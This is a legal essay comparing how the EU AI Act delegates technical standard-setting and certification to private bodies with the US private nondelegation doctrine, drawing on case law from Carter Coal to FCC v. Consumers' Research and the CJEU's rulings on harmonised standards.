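# Private standards and private certifiers: the EU AI Act compared with US limits on private delegation

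## The two legal systems and the question they answer differently

The EU AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence and entered into force on 1 August 2024. Its strictest rules apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps doctors read scans or employers sift applicants. Private organisations do much of the work of putting those rules into practice. CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations, write the technical standards at the European Commission's request. Other bodies, many of them companies, certify some high-risk systems before they reach the market.

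Under the private nondelegation doctrine in US constitutional law, the federal government may not give unsupervised governmental power to a private party. The doctrine does not bind the EU, so this comparison is a thought experiment about which parts of the AI Act would survive a lawsuit if Congress passed a copy of it, with private bodies in the same roles.

Legislators in both the EU and the US can require an AI system to be accurate enough for its purpose, but they cannot easily specify how accurate a tumour detector or a credit-scoring system must be, which test data to use, or how to revise these requirements when methods change. Most of the people who can specify these things work for firms that build such systems or for bodies that those firms pay. A legislature that wants their knowledge has to involve them in setting the requirements, even though they have a stake in the outcome.

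### The EU model

Europe's model grew out of frustration with detailed legislation. Until the mid-1980s the European Community tried to remove trade barriers by writing technical specifications into directives, product by product. In March 1985 a British minister told Parliament that this harmonisation had proved "disappointingly slow" (Hansard, 1985). The European Commission had proposed in January, "in the interests of efficiency and speed", that Community law should define essential requirements and leave the rest to standards. National governments took up the idea in the Council of the European Communities' *Council Resolution of 7 May 1985 on a new approach* (1985).

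Under the New Approach, legislation sets only the essential requirements for a product, and private standards organisations supply the technical detail. CEN's *The 'New Approach'* puts this limit on legislation first among four founding principles. Manufacturers may prove compliance without following the standards, but most have good reason to follow them, because authorities must presume that a product built to the relevant standard meets the legal requirements that standard covers.

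In 2008 the EU rebuilt this method as the New Legislative Framework, its common model for product law. *European product act*, Ashton's briefing for members of the European Parliament, describes the framework's two main texts. Decision 768/2008 is a template of provisions, including rules on assessors and assessment procedures, that legislators carry over into each new product law to keep the laws consistent. Regulation 765/2008 governs accreditation, the check on whether the assessors themselves are competent, and keeps that check public and non-commercial. The regulation also covered market surveillance until the EU gave that subject its own regulation in 2019.

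The AI Act applies this product model to software, and extends it from health and safety to fundamental rights. The work divides as follows.

| Element | What it does under the AI Act | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Essential requirements | State binding duties in general terms, chiefly in Articles 8 to 15 | The European Parliament and the Council |
| Harmonised standards | Supply technical detail and, once the Commission cites them in the EU's Official Journal, a presumption of conformity | CEN and CENELEC, at the Commission's request |
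| Conformity assessment | Checks a system against the requirements before sale or use | The provider itself or a notified body, an independent assessor that a member state has designated |
| CE marking | Declares that the system meets the requirements | The provider |
| Market surveillance | Finds and corrects non-compliant systems after they reach the market | National authorities and, for some systems, the Commission's AI Office |

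Public officials act at the start and end of this chain, and private organisations do most of the work in between. Officials check few products after sale. Ashton reports that authorities checked 102 products per million inhabitants in 2024, across all kinds of products, a level the Commission calls "insufficient". For most products, the standard and the assessment before sale therefore matter more than anything an official does later.

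EU law limits delegation under a rule the Court of Justice set in *Meroni* in 1958. But the framework developed around another safeguard, in which the law itself imposes the binding duty and the private standard is formally optional.

### Which AI systems are high-risk, and from when

The EU AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk by two routes. The first covers a system that is a product, or a safety component of one, under the EU laws listed in Annex I, if the relevant law requires third-party assessment. Medical devices are an example. The second covers the sensitive uses listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, access to essential services such as credit and welfare benefits, law enforcement, migration, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A provider may still conclude that a system on the Annex III list poses no significant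 risk of harm and is therefore not high-risk, but it must document that judgment and register the system.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended both the AI Act's categories and its timetable. A "safety component" is now a part whose purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health, safety or property, or whose failure would endanger them. Features that serve only convenience or performance are excluded unless their failure would be dangerous. Machinery is now largely outside the AI Act's direct scope, and the Commission must instead add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules.

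The new dates are 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses, a delay of sixteen months, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, a delay of one year. The rules apply to systems put on the market before those dates only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Late standards were one reason for the postponement, as the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) notes, and the slow creation of national authorities was another. The standards are legally optional, but the EU model depends so much on the private committees writing them that the legislature moved its own deadline partly because the committees had not finished.

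### The US rule in three cases

The American rule comes from a dispute over the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act, which Congress passed in 1935 to end a ruinous price and wage war among mines. Under the Act, producers of more than two-thirds of the nation's annual tonnage, together with more than half of the mine workers, could fix maximum hours for the whole industry. Similar majorities in each district could fix minimum wages there, and these terms bound everyone else. The Act imposed a 15 per cent tax on coal sales and returned nine-tenths of it to producers who accepted its code. The government and its contractors would buy no coal from those who refused. James Walter Carter, president and stockholder of the Carter Coal Company, sued to stop the company from accepting the code.

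In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co* (1936), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for Carter on two grounds. The first, which the Court has since abandoned, was that the labour provisions went beyond Congress's power over interstate commerce. The second, which has lasted, was that letting a majority of producers and miners regulate the rest was "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form". The Court reasoned that officials are at least presumed to be disinterested, while the interests of these private persons "may be and often are adverse" to those of others in the same business. Some coal producers favoured the code and others opposed it, depending on where and against whom they competed. The Court considered producing coal a private activity and regulating its production a governmental one, and held that the Constitution does not allow private producers to regulate other people's businesses, least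 of all their competitors'.

Congress responded in 1937 with a new statute that dropped the labour provisions, kept a scheme for fixing prices, and placed that scheme under a federal commission. About twenty district boards of coal producers proposed minimum prices under standards written in the statute, and the commission could approve, disapprove or modify the proposals. An Arkansas mining company challenged the arrangement. It had stayed out of the code and so owed a 19.5 per cent tax on its sales.

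This time, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), the Court upheld the industry's role. It found that the code members "function subordinately to the Commission", which sets the prices and has "authority and surveillance" over their activities, so the industry was not making law. This is the subordination test. The decisive change since 1936 was that a public body now made the final decision, since the boards of 1940 were no less self-interested than the majorities of 1936 and the tax on outsiders had gone up.

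How real must that last word be? The Court came back to this in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecommunications carriers must pay into a fund that subsidises service for rural areas, people on low incomes, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) sets the rate each quarter with a simple fraction:

contribution factor = projected expenses of the fund ÷ projected revenues of the carriers

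A carrier pays the factor times its projected revenue. For the first quarter of 2022 the factor was 25.2 per cent, so a carrier expecting $1 million in covered revenue owed $252,000. A private non-profit corporation, the Universal Service Administrative Company, prepares the projections used to calculate the factor. Consumers' Research, the group that challenged the factor, argued that the FCC had in effect given a private company the power to set it.

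The Court disagreed by six votes to three. The FCC appoints the company's board and approves its budget. The company may not make policy, and must ask the FCC when a rule is unclear. The FCC reviews the company's projections, revises them if necessary, and only then issues the contribution factor. The challengers replied that this review was a rubber stamp. The majority considered it enough that private recommendations cannot take effect without an agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a low rejection rate proves little, because the company and the FCC may settle their differences informally beforehand, or the task may be so narrow that little remains to dispute.

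That last explanation matters for technical standards because a committee that decides how a provider should test an AI system for bias has far more room for judgment than the company does. Adding up revenue forms is arithmetic, and even the company's harder task, estimating expenses, follows FCC rules on who may receive subsidies and how much. The Court wrote that approval suffices "in such schemes", and a future court could read those words narrowly. But the Court also upheld the role of the coal boards of 1940, which used plenty of judgment in proposing actual prices. The better reading is that formal agency control matters more than the breadth of the private task.

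### Neighbouring rules and the grounds beneath them

A much weaker limit applies when Congress delegates to an agency. The statute must supply an "intelligible principle" that makes clear the general policy the agency is to pursue and the boundaries of its authority. The *Harvard Law Review*'s note on the 2025 case *FCC v. Consumers' Research* calls the doctrine "remarkably lax" and counts only two times the Supreme Court has used it to strike down legislation, both in 1935. The Court has upheld an instruction to set "fair and equitable" prices. A federal copy of the AI Act's essential requirements, which call for appropriate accuracy and human oversight, would very probably satisfy this test too.

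The two limits apply separately. In the 2025 case, the appeals court had ruled that the FCC's broad power and its reliance on a private company together violated the Constitution, even if neither did so alone. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. One rule stops agencies from legislating and the other stops private entities from governing, and a scheme that violates neither rule is lawful. A carefully drafted statute therefore does not by itself make an unsupervised private regulator lawful.

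The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) sets out two possible foundations for the private rule. One is the separation of powers, under which federal power belongs to the branches of government and not to private parties. The other is the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process, which protects a person's liberty and property from the whims of a rival. *Carter Coal* rests expressly on due process, and *A Modest Revision of Accepted Wisdom* (2017), a post on a constitutional law blog, gives the same interpretation. Two of the three precedents in the opinion support it, because they concerned city ordinances that let neighbours restrict what an owner could build, and the separation of federal powers does not apply to cities.

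Whether the limit rests on the separation of powers or on due process affects which delegations are open to challenge. Giving unsupervised power to a disinterested charity offends the separation of powers but raises less of a due process problem than giving it to a committee of competitors. *Sunshine Anthracite* suggests that real agency control cures both problems, since the boards in that case were made up of competitors. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, who joined the 2025 majority, doubts that an independent private nondelegation doctrine exists, because she finds no support for a blanket ban in the Constitution's text. If the Court adopted her view, due process would be the main limit left.

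### Three questions for any scheme

The body that decides is the one whose act gives a rule or certificate its legal force, whatever label it carries. Congress declared that the passenger railway Amtrak was not part of the government, yet the Supreme Court has twice treated it as governmental for constitutional purposes. In 2015 the Court did so because the political branches had created Amtrak, controlled its board and defined its mission. An organisation that a statute calls private may therefore fall under the lenient test for agencies.

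An agency has more control over a private proposal if it can rewrite it than if it can only reject it, because an agency that can only reject must accept the private draft as written or go without. The coal commission could modify prices. The FCC can revise the projections, and it has a further 14 days after publication to change the contribution factor.

Anyone aggrieved by an action of the universal service company can ask the FCC to review it afresh. A coal producer whom the commission refused an exemption could go to a federal appeals court, though the judges had to accept the commission's factual findings if substantial evidence supported them. A right of challenge is worth less when the private decision takes effect immediately and review comes months later. The appeals courts have been split since 2025 over private enforcement of that kind.

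## How a private standard gains legal effect in the EU and in the US

### From the Commission's request to the Official Journal

Under Regulation 1025/2012, the EU's general law on standardisation, the procedure starts with a standardisation request, in which the European Commission tells CEN and CENELEC which legal requirements it wants standards to cover. The European Ombudsman dates the AI request to May 2023, more than a year before the AI Act entered into force. The Commission replaced it in 2025 with a version matched to the final law. The Commission lists ten areas for the standards to cover: risk management, data governance and quality, logging, transparency towards users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.

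JTC 21, a joint technical committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, drafts the standards. Experts apply to join through their national standards bodies. According to the European Commission's reply to an Ombudsman inquiry, seven Commission officials are registered as observers, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act's implementation. They have no vote and write no text, but they explain the law and try to catch problems early. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found faults in the standards' level of technical detail, their scope and how they fitted together.

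A finished draft goes to public enquiry, where any interested party may comment, followed normally by a formal vote of the national standards bodies. The Commission then assesses the text against the AI Act and its own request, using a checklist agreed with CEN and CENELEC. A standard must leave no room for arbitrary choices, set tests that others can reproduce, and avoid interpreting the law.

The Commission can then cite the standard in the Official Journal, cite it with restrictions (for instance, by withholding the presumption of conformity from one clause), or refuse. It cannot rewrite the text. If the standard follows EU procedure and fits the essential requirements, the Commission considers itself "not empowered to interfere in the drafting of the standards on substance". Regulation 1025/2012 also limits its freedom to refuse by requiring it to publish the reference without delay once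 a standard satisfies the requirements it aims to cover.

The text has no special legal effect until it is cited. Citation triggers the presumption of conformity under Article 40 of the AI Act, and an authority that disagrees has to prove its case. The European Parliament or a member state can still formally object if it thinks the standard falls short, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. Companies and citizens cannot use this procedure.

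### EN 18286, the first AI Act standard

Article 17 of the AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to run a quality management system, meaning documented internal procedures for design, testing and correction. The Commission rejected an existing international standard for managing AI, ISO/IEC 42001, for this purpose because its aim and concept of risk differ from the Act's. JTC 21 therefore wrote a new standard, EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* describes it as a framework for governance, documentation and control over a system's life cycle, for use in any sector.

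CEN and CENELEC missed deadlines of April and August 2025 for the wider programme. In October their technical boards agreed on emergency measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* sets out. A small group of experts already active in JTC 21 would finish six of the most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well at public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The working groups would still see each draft for final comments. But if a draft skips the vote, JTC 21 deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version, so a standard can reach the Commission with faults that commenters have already pointed out.

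The enquiry on EN 18286 opened on 30 October 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC adopted standard on quality management system for EU AI Act*. The Commission cited it through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, and it took legal effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The process took 41 months from the request. It finished more than a year after the second deadline, but was much faster than the six years the Commission estimates for an average European standard.

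Standards for the other nine areas are still missing, although CEN and CENELEC had aimed to finish the delayed ones by the end of 2026. EN 18286 mainly covers how a company organises its work. The missing standards on accuracy, robustness and data quality must specify how to measure errors and bias, and perhaps how much of either is acceptable. Those are the choices a US court would be most likely to see as policy.

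### Common specifications and the planned reform

Article 41 of the AI Act lets the Commission set technical rules itself. It may adopt common specifications if CEN and CENELEC decline a request, miss the deadline, depart from the request or give too little attention to fundamental rights. It may do so only if it also has no prospect of citing a suitable harmonised standard within a reasonable time. A provider that follows common specifications gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. A provider that does not follow them must justify its own solution as at least equivalent, so common specifications are harder to ignore than a harmonised standard. Once the Commission cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specifications.

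CEN and CENELEC's missed deadlines satisfied one of these conditions in 2025, but the Commission told the Ombudsman that it had no plans to use Article 41 and might fill the gaps with guidance. It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

Part of the difficulty is finding people to write the specifications. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), a trade association for technology companies, argues that the expertise is in CEN, CENELEC and ETSI, the EU's three recognised standards organisations, and that any attempt to match them would create "a parallel structure". DIGITALEUROPE's members benefit from keeping the work there, but the argument is plausible because the Commission would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists. National Board of Trade Sweden's *Common Specifications* also points to unresolved copyright questions.

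The EU is nevertheless extending the fallback to other product laws, and its institutions reached a deal on common specifications for them in June 2026. The March version of the bill, in the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), covers laws on machinery, batteries, protective equipment, gas appliances, cableways and ecodesign. The Swedish board had warned that acting before the general reform of standardisation would risk fragmented rules.

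That reform began as part of the European Product Act, the Commission's plan to revise the New Legislative Framework, market surveillance and standardisation together by the end of September 2026. A Council of the EU document (2026) instead describes a package in which a Product Act would combine the New Legislative Framework and market surveillance, while standardisation would have its own regulation. The Commission announced the standardisation proposal on 6 October, about a week late (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

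The proposal would replace Regulation 1025/2012. It sets clearer deadlines and describes common specifications as a targeted fallback, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Companies could rely on interim documents while a full standard is being prepared, and other standards organisations could contribute to urgent or highly specialised work. The Commission expects average development time to fall from six years to four.

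In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal on behalf of the open-source group OpenForum Europe and notes that the current system has adapted poorly to software. Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), written with two other business groups, supports the aims but calls for stronger representation of small firms. The Parliament and the Council still have to agree on the text.

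### Who sits on the committees

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominated the AI committees. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name their clients, and release minutes and working documents. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry that September.

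The Commission replied that it holds no official figures on who takes part. JTC 21's membership list omits the experts' professional affiliations. In March 2025, the committee's own inclusiveness group launched a questionnaire, which found that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. This is weak evidence against industry dominance, because the result depends on who answered, "independents" may include consultants with industry clients, and a headcount doesn't show who does the drafting. The Commission added that industry rightly has a central role, because the work needs technical specialists and companies are the main users of the standards.

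Four EU-funded organisations represent other interests. Small Business Standards chairs the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. The consumer body ANEC has experts in every working group and contributed to EN 18286 from the start, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026). The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) leads the inclusiveness group, while the environmental coalition ECOS mostly watches. Their average EU grants range from €366,000 a year for ETUC to €1.65 million for Small Business Standards and cover their standards work on every kind of product.

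Outsiders see little of the drafting. CEN and CENELEC's rules restrict working documents to participating bodies, and ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) carries a notice that all ongoing projects are confidential. The two organisations summarised their transparency practices for the inquiry, and the Commission credited JTC 21 with extra efforts to inform the public. But the Commission opposed releasing drafts and minutes, arguing that they are not part of EU law before citation and that disclosure would harm CEN and CENELEC's commercial interests.

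In April 2026 Anjinho (2026) asked for a meeting to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to require more openness. The inquiry closed on 25 November without a finding of maladministration, according to the case record published with the European Commission's reply. Two days later the Ombudsman announced a request that the Commission make the development of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The Ombudsman cannot compel the Commission to comply.

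### How US agencies adopt private standards

The US government also prefers private standards to its own. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 (NTTAA) directs federal agencies to use standards from voluntary consensus bodies unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. An agency that writes its own must explain why to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the president's executive office. Under OMB's Circular A-119, a consensus body should be open and balanced, give participants due process and a right of appeal, and decide by general agreement. Agency staff may join the committees and, unlike Commission observers in JTC 21, vote. Under the circular, each agency may still reject the resulting standard.

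A US agency usually makes a private standard binding through incorporation by reference. It proposes a regulation that names the standard, takes public comments, and issues a final rule with the approval of the Director of the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Companies must then follow the standard like any other part of the regulation. The agency can attach its own conditions, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does when it incorporates engineers' codes for reactor components.

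Federal Register rules limit incorporation to the edition that the agency names. If the private body revises its standard, the old edition remains law until the agency issues a new rule. This prevents the private body from changing the law by itself, but it also leaves outdated standards in force. EU citation works similarly, since the Commission cites a dated edition and must assess a revised one before citing it.

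Congress has sometimes made exceptions for future editions. Under a 2008 law, when the private organisation ASTM International revises its toy safety standard, the new text becomes a federal rule 180 days after ASTM notifies the Consumer Product Safety Commission. The agency can stop this by finding within 90 days that the revision does not improve safety. A private text can therefore become binding if the agency does nothing, which the EU procedure does not allow.

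The closest US counterpart to a harmonised standard is in medical device law. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may recognise all or part of a private standard, and a manufacturer may then declare conformity with it to satisfy part of the agency's requirements. Manufacturers can choose to show that they meet those requirements in another way, and the FDA can withdraw its recognition.

### Would a US copy survive?

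If Congress enacted the AI Act's essential requirements and told an agency to cite private standards that give a presumption of conformity, the government would first argue that this delegates no power. It would say that the binding duty comes from Congress and that a provider could meet it without using the standard.

Challengers would reply that a choice is not real if the consequences of refusing are severe enough. The coal code of 1935 was also formally voluntary, but in *Carter Coal* the Supreme Court treated it as compulsory because of the tax on those who refused it. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a provider of a biometric system may assess its own product if it fully applies cited standards or common specifications. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it. Even where the Act does not make self-assessment depend on applying the standard, a provider that ignores the standard must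 decide for itself what "appropriate" accuracy means, and an authority may disagree.

The government has the stronger argument for most systems. A coal company that stayed out of the code paid the tax however well it treated its miners, whereas an AI provider that ignores the standard can still prove that its system is lawful. The case is closer for biometrics, where the statute itself disadvantages providers that depart from the private standard. A cautious court would probably assume that some power has passed to the private standard-setter and ask whether the agency supervises its use.

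Citation helps the government's case because it is a formal decision by a public body. *Consumers' Research* suggests that this decision would count even if the agency rarely refused a standard.

A delegation is at greater constitutional risk when the agency cannot edit the private body's text. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Act of 2020 (HISA) let a private corporation, the Authority, write national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the oversight of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Ordinary rules needed FTC approval, but the FTC had to approve any rule consistent with the statute and could only recommend changes to those it rejected. In November 2022 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, held this arrangement unconstitutional. It reasoned that the FTC could not change the rules and that its review for consistency did not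 cover the Authority's policy choices. The court found that the FTC's limited power to issue temporary rules was not enough to make the arrangement constitutional.

Congress amended HISA within six weeks, letting the FTC "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules. The Sixth Circuit upheld the amended Act in March 2023. In 2024 the Fifth Circuit accepted that the change had cured the defect in rule-making, but a separate dispute over enforcement continued.

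A US agency with the European Commission's powers would be in a position uncomfortably close to the FTC's in 2022. It would have to cite a standard that satisfied the law and could not change the standard's technical content. Challengers would compare Article 41 to the FTC's power to issue temporary rules, arguing that both are available only when the normal process fails.

The government would have two good replies. First, a cited standard is optional, whereas HISA's rules bound everyone in the sport. Second, an agency deciding whether a standard secures appropriate accuracy has to judge its substance, because the statute gives no figure to check against. *Consumers' Research* may also have weakened the 2022 ruling, since its language about approval would fit the original HISA too. But the FCC could revise the private company's projections, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether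 approval is enough when an agency cannot make changes. The copy would probably survive because its standards are optional, though defending it in the Fifth Circuit would be risky. Congress could remove most of the risk by letting the agency amend the standards it cites.

Industry's influence on the committees would revive the due process objection in *Carter Coal*. A large developer could press for tests that its own systems pass easily and smaller rivals can barely afford, and confidential affiliations would make this hard to detect. The best answer to the objection is *Sunshine Anthracite*, which accepted boards of competitors under a public commission. But that commission could modify the boards' proposals. An agency that can only accept or refuse a competitor's draft could rely less on the precedent, especially when refusal would leave the whole industry without a standard.

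## What EU courts have held about harmonised standards

### James Elliott and the cracked building

For three decades after 1985, lawyers assumed that harmonised standards were voluntary private documents outside EU law, until a contract dispute over crushed rock changed that. James Elliott Construction, an Irish builder, put up a youth centre in Ballymun, Dublin, and laid its floors on crushed rock supplied by Irish Asphalt. The floors and ceilings cracked so badly that nobody could use the building. The builder paid €1.5 million for repairs and in 2008 sought compensation from the supplier.

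Ireland's High Court found in 2011 that the aggregate contained pyrite, a sulphur-bearing mineral, and had caused the damage. The aggregate failed the Irish version of EN 13242:2002, particularly on sulphur content. CEN had written that standard at the European Commission's request under the EU's construction products directive, and the Commission published its reference in the Official Journal in 2003. The court held that the supplier had broken its duty under Irish sales law to supply goods of "merchantable quality" that were fit for their purpose.

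Ireland's Supreme Court rejected the supplier's appeal on Irish law but referred several questions to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. It asked whether the Court could interpret a privately written standard. If so, it asked whether the builder had to prove a breach with the tests named in the standard, carried out when the rock was produced or supplied. The builder's evidence came from rock dug out of the finished building, so a rule that only early tests counted would have helped the supplier. The Supreme Court also asked whether an Irish judge had to presume that rock meeting the standard was of merchantable quality.

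Before the Court ruled in this case, Advocate General Manuel Campos Sánchez-Bordona gave it a non-binding opinion. He proposed treating harmonised standards as acts of the EU's own institutions, and described the system as a "controlled" delegation of legislative power to a private body. Medzmariashvili predicted in *Opening the ECJ's Door to Harmonised European Standards* that the Court would create "a New Approach to the New Approach" if it followed the opinion.

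The Court took a more modest approach in *James Elliott Construction Limited v Irish Asphalt Limited* (2016), relying on earlier cases in which it had interpreted acts of outside bodies because those acts implemented EU law, even when they were not binding. It reasoned that the text of the standard determines which products get the presumption of conformity. Those products can circulate throughout the EU, and member states may not impose extra requirements on them. A private organisation writes the standard, but the Court called it "a necessary implementation measure" that the directive's essential requirements strictly govern. The Commission starts, manages and monitors the work, and the standard has no legal effect until the Commission publishes its reference. The Court concluded that such a standard "forms part of EU law".

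Manufacturers could also prove compliance in other ways, but the Court held that the standard still had legal effects. If the US copied the AI Act, the government's first defence would be that an optional standard delegates nothing. That defence would be harder to make before judges who reasoned as the Court did.

The Court nevertheless held that the standard did not decide the contract dispute. The directive existed to remove barriers to trade, so the standard did not bind an Irish judge on how or when a buyer must prove a breach of contract. The presumption of conformity served the same limited purpose, so the judge did not have to treat compliant rock as merchantable. These answers removed the last obstacle to the builder's victory. By the same reasoning, an employer who buys a defective system for screening job applicants could probably sue the provider under national contract law even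 if the system followed every cited standard.

### The narrow and the broad reading

Lawyers disagree about what follows from the words "part of EU law". The law firm Redeker Sellner Dahs read them narrowly in a 2020 legal opinion on the harmonised standards system for Germany's economics ministry. It argued that the Court had settled only its own power to interpret standards, which remain private and voluntary. The Commission had reacted to the judgment by checking drafts more closely, which slowed citation, but the firm argued that the judgment did not require the closer checks. CEN and CENELEC also favour a narrow reading.

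Many scholars think the judgment implies wider duties. Cuccuru, in *The Public and Private Sides of Harmonized Standards*, thinks it opens the way for judges to become more involved in technical standardisation. Van Cleynenbreugel and Demoulin (2017), in *The EP's 'European Standards' Resolution in the wake of James Elliott Construction*, expected the Court to assess the legality of standards as well as their meaning. They also noted that in July 2017 the European Parliament called for more control and accountability. In the fullest version of this view, the public must be able to read standards, courts must be able to review them, and the Commission must be accountable for those it cites.

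The narrow reading correctly describes what the Court had to decide, since the Irish judges asked only about interpretation and contract law. But the Court relied on the standards' legal effect and the Commission's control over them, which are also reasons for publication and review. Later judgments have largely supported the broad reading on publication.

### Free access to standards

In 2018 Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal texts online, and the Irish group Right to Know asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel in objects that touch the skin. The Commission refused, citing the commercial interests of the standards organisations. The EU's General Court, which sits below the Court of Justice, upheld the refusal in 2021.

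The Court of Justice overturned both decisions in March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org v Commission*. Building on *James Elliott*, it held that people must be able to find out what EU law contains, including the standards that form part of it. It therefore found an overriding public interest in disclosure under the EU's regulation on access to documents. The Court did not make clear whether the Commission must publish standards in full or only supply them on request, or whether copyright in them survives (Verfassungsblog, 2024).

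The standards organisations read the judgment narrowly. CEN and CENELEC's *Copyright protection of Harmonized Standards not in question* (2024) concludes that harmonised standards are still protected by copyright, and *The ruling of the European Court of Justice strengthens the proven division* (2024), by Germany's national standards body, DIN, takes the same position. The Commission read the judgment much more widely. According to *Uncertainty in standardisation*, a report by the Swedish trade board, Kommerskollegium, the Commission concluded that the public must have free access to all harmonised standards, including those based on international ones, and that the standards organisations were not owed compensation.

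The two main international standards organisations, ISO and IEC, sued in December 2024 to annul a Commission decision releasing some of their texts. According to the court notice, *Action brought on 6 December 2024* (2025), they argue that the 2024 judgment covered only European harmonised standards and that the Commission took their intellectual property without fair compensation. They also object that the Commission would send the texts to anyone in the world, including people to whom EU law does not apply. The General Court does not appear to have ruled yet. Its decision will matter for AI because JTC 21, the committee drafting the AI Act standards, can adopt ISO and IEC texts as European standards.

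A separate dispute concerns standards that EU law makes compulsory. An EU directive limits tar, nicotine and carbon monoxide from cigarettes and requires laboratories to measure them by ISO methods, which the EU never published in its Official Journal. Stichting Rookpreventie Jeugd, a Dutch foundation against youth smoking, objected that the ISO method does not account for smokers partly covering the filter. In 2022 the Court of Justice upheld the directive but held that unpublished standards cannot be enforced against the public in general, though they can bind companies that have access to the official text through a standards body.

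A Rotterdam court concluded that the ISO method did not bind the foundation. In *Nederlandse Voedsel- en Warenautoriteit and Others* (2026), the Court of Justice ruled that the foundation could not insist on another method, because it had actual access to the official text. But access to such standards must be "general, effective, without charge and non-discriminatory". The Court's press release, *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026), adds that the EU must bear the cost of creating that access.

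CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment as confirming the current approach and leaving copyright untouched. The Court did not abolish copyright, but according to the *Monthly case law digest April 2026* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2026), the public interest in disclosure must prevail over a standards body's intellectual property rights when someone like the foundation requests a compulsory standard. The finding on costs also gives standards bodies an argument for payment. It is less certain that this finding extends to the AI Act's standards, which are optional.

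Access in practice is still limited. KAN, a German organisation that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, reports in *The end of the "paywall" for standards* that 3,614 of the 24,982 standards CEN and CENELEC maintained in early 2026 were harmonised. DIN offered 446 of them free on its platform. People can read these online but must buy a licence to download or print them. The court rulings concern finished standards, and JTC 21's drafts remain confidential, so the rulings also do little for anyone who wants to influence an AI standard while it is being written.

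### Access to standards in the United States

Public.Resource.Org has also litigated this issue in the United States, where it is based. It posted private standards that governments had incorporated into law, and ASTM International and two other standards organisations sued it for copyright infringement. In 2023 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit ruled in *ASTM v. Public.Resource.Org* that this non-commercial posting was fair use, a defence that allows some copying without permission. The court did not decide whether a standard loses its copyright when it becomes law.

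In a preliminary ruling in April 2026, the Third Circuit refused to order UpCodes, a for-profit company, to take down ASTM standards during ASTM's lawsuit, because UpCodes was likely to win on fair use. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Am. Soc'y for Testing & Materials v. UpCodes, Inc* (2026), UpCodes had posted ten standards that form part of a building code adopted by Philadelphia and other places. Anyone with an account could read them free, while subscribers paid for extra tools. The evidence on lost sales was unclear, and the judges acknowledged that serious losses could deter ASTM from updating its standards.

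The European right is stronger in one respect, because a citizen can demand the text from the Commission, while the two US rulings protect someone who already has a copy and publishes it. The US rulings also concern standards incorporated into law, so someone who published optional AI standards under a US version of the Act would have a less certain defence. They could point out that a presumption of conformity is a legal effect, and that the Third Circuit allowed UpCodes to copy even "non-mandatory" passages because these "still have legal effect".

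### Annulling a standard or its citation

Someone who can read a standard and thinks it unlawful would probably still fail in a direct action to annul it. Under Article 263 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, the EU courts can annul acts of EU institutions, bodies, offices and agencies. CEN and CENELEC are private associations, and in *James Elliott* the Court relied on its case law about acts of bodies outside that list.

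The Commission's decision to cite a standard is easier to challenge than the standard itself. In *Global Garden Products Italy v Commission* (2017), the General Court accepted that an action for annulment can be brought against such a decision. Germany later challenged Commission decisions on standards for wood flooring and sports surfaces, arguing that the standards gave too little protection against dangerous substances. The General Court examined the complaint and rejected it in 2019, and Germany lost its appeal in 2020. If such a challenge succeeded, the standard would lose its presumption of conformity, but CEN could still sell it as a private document.

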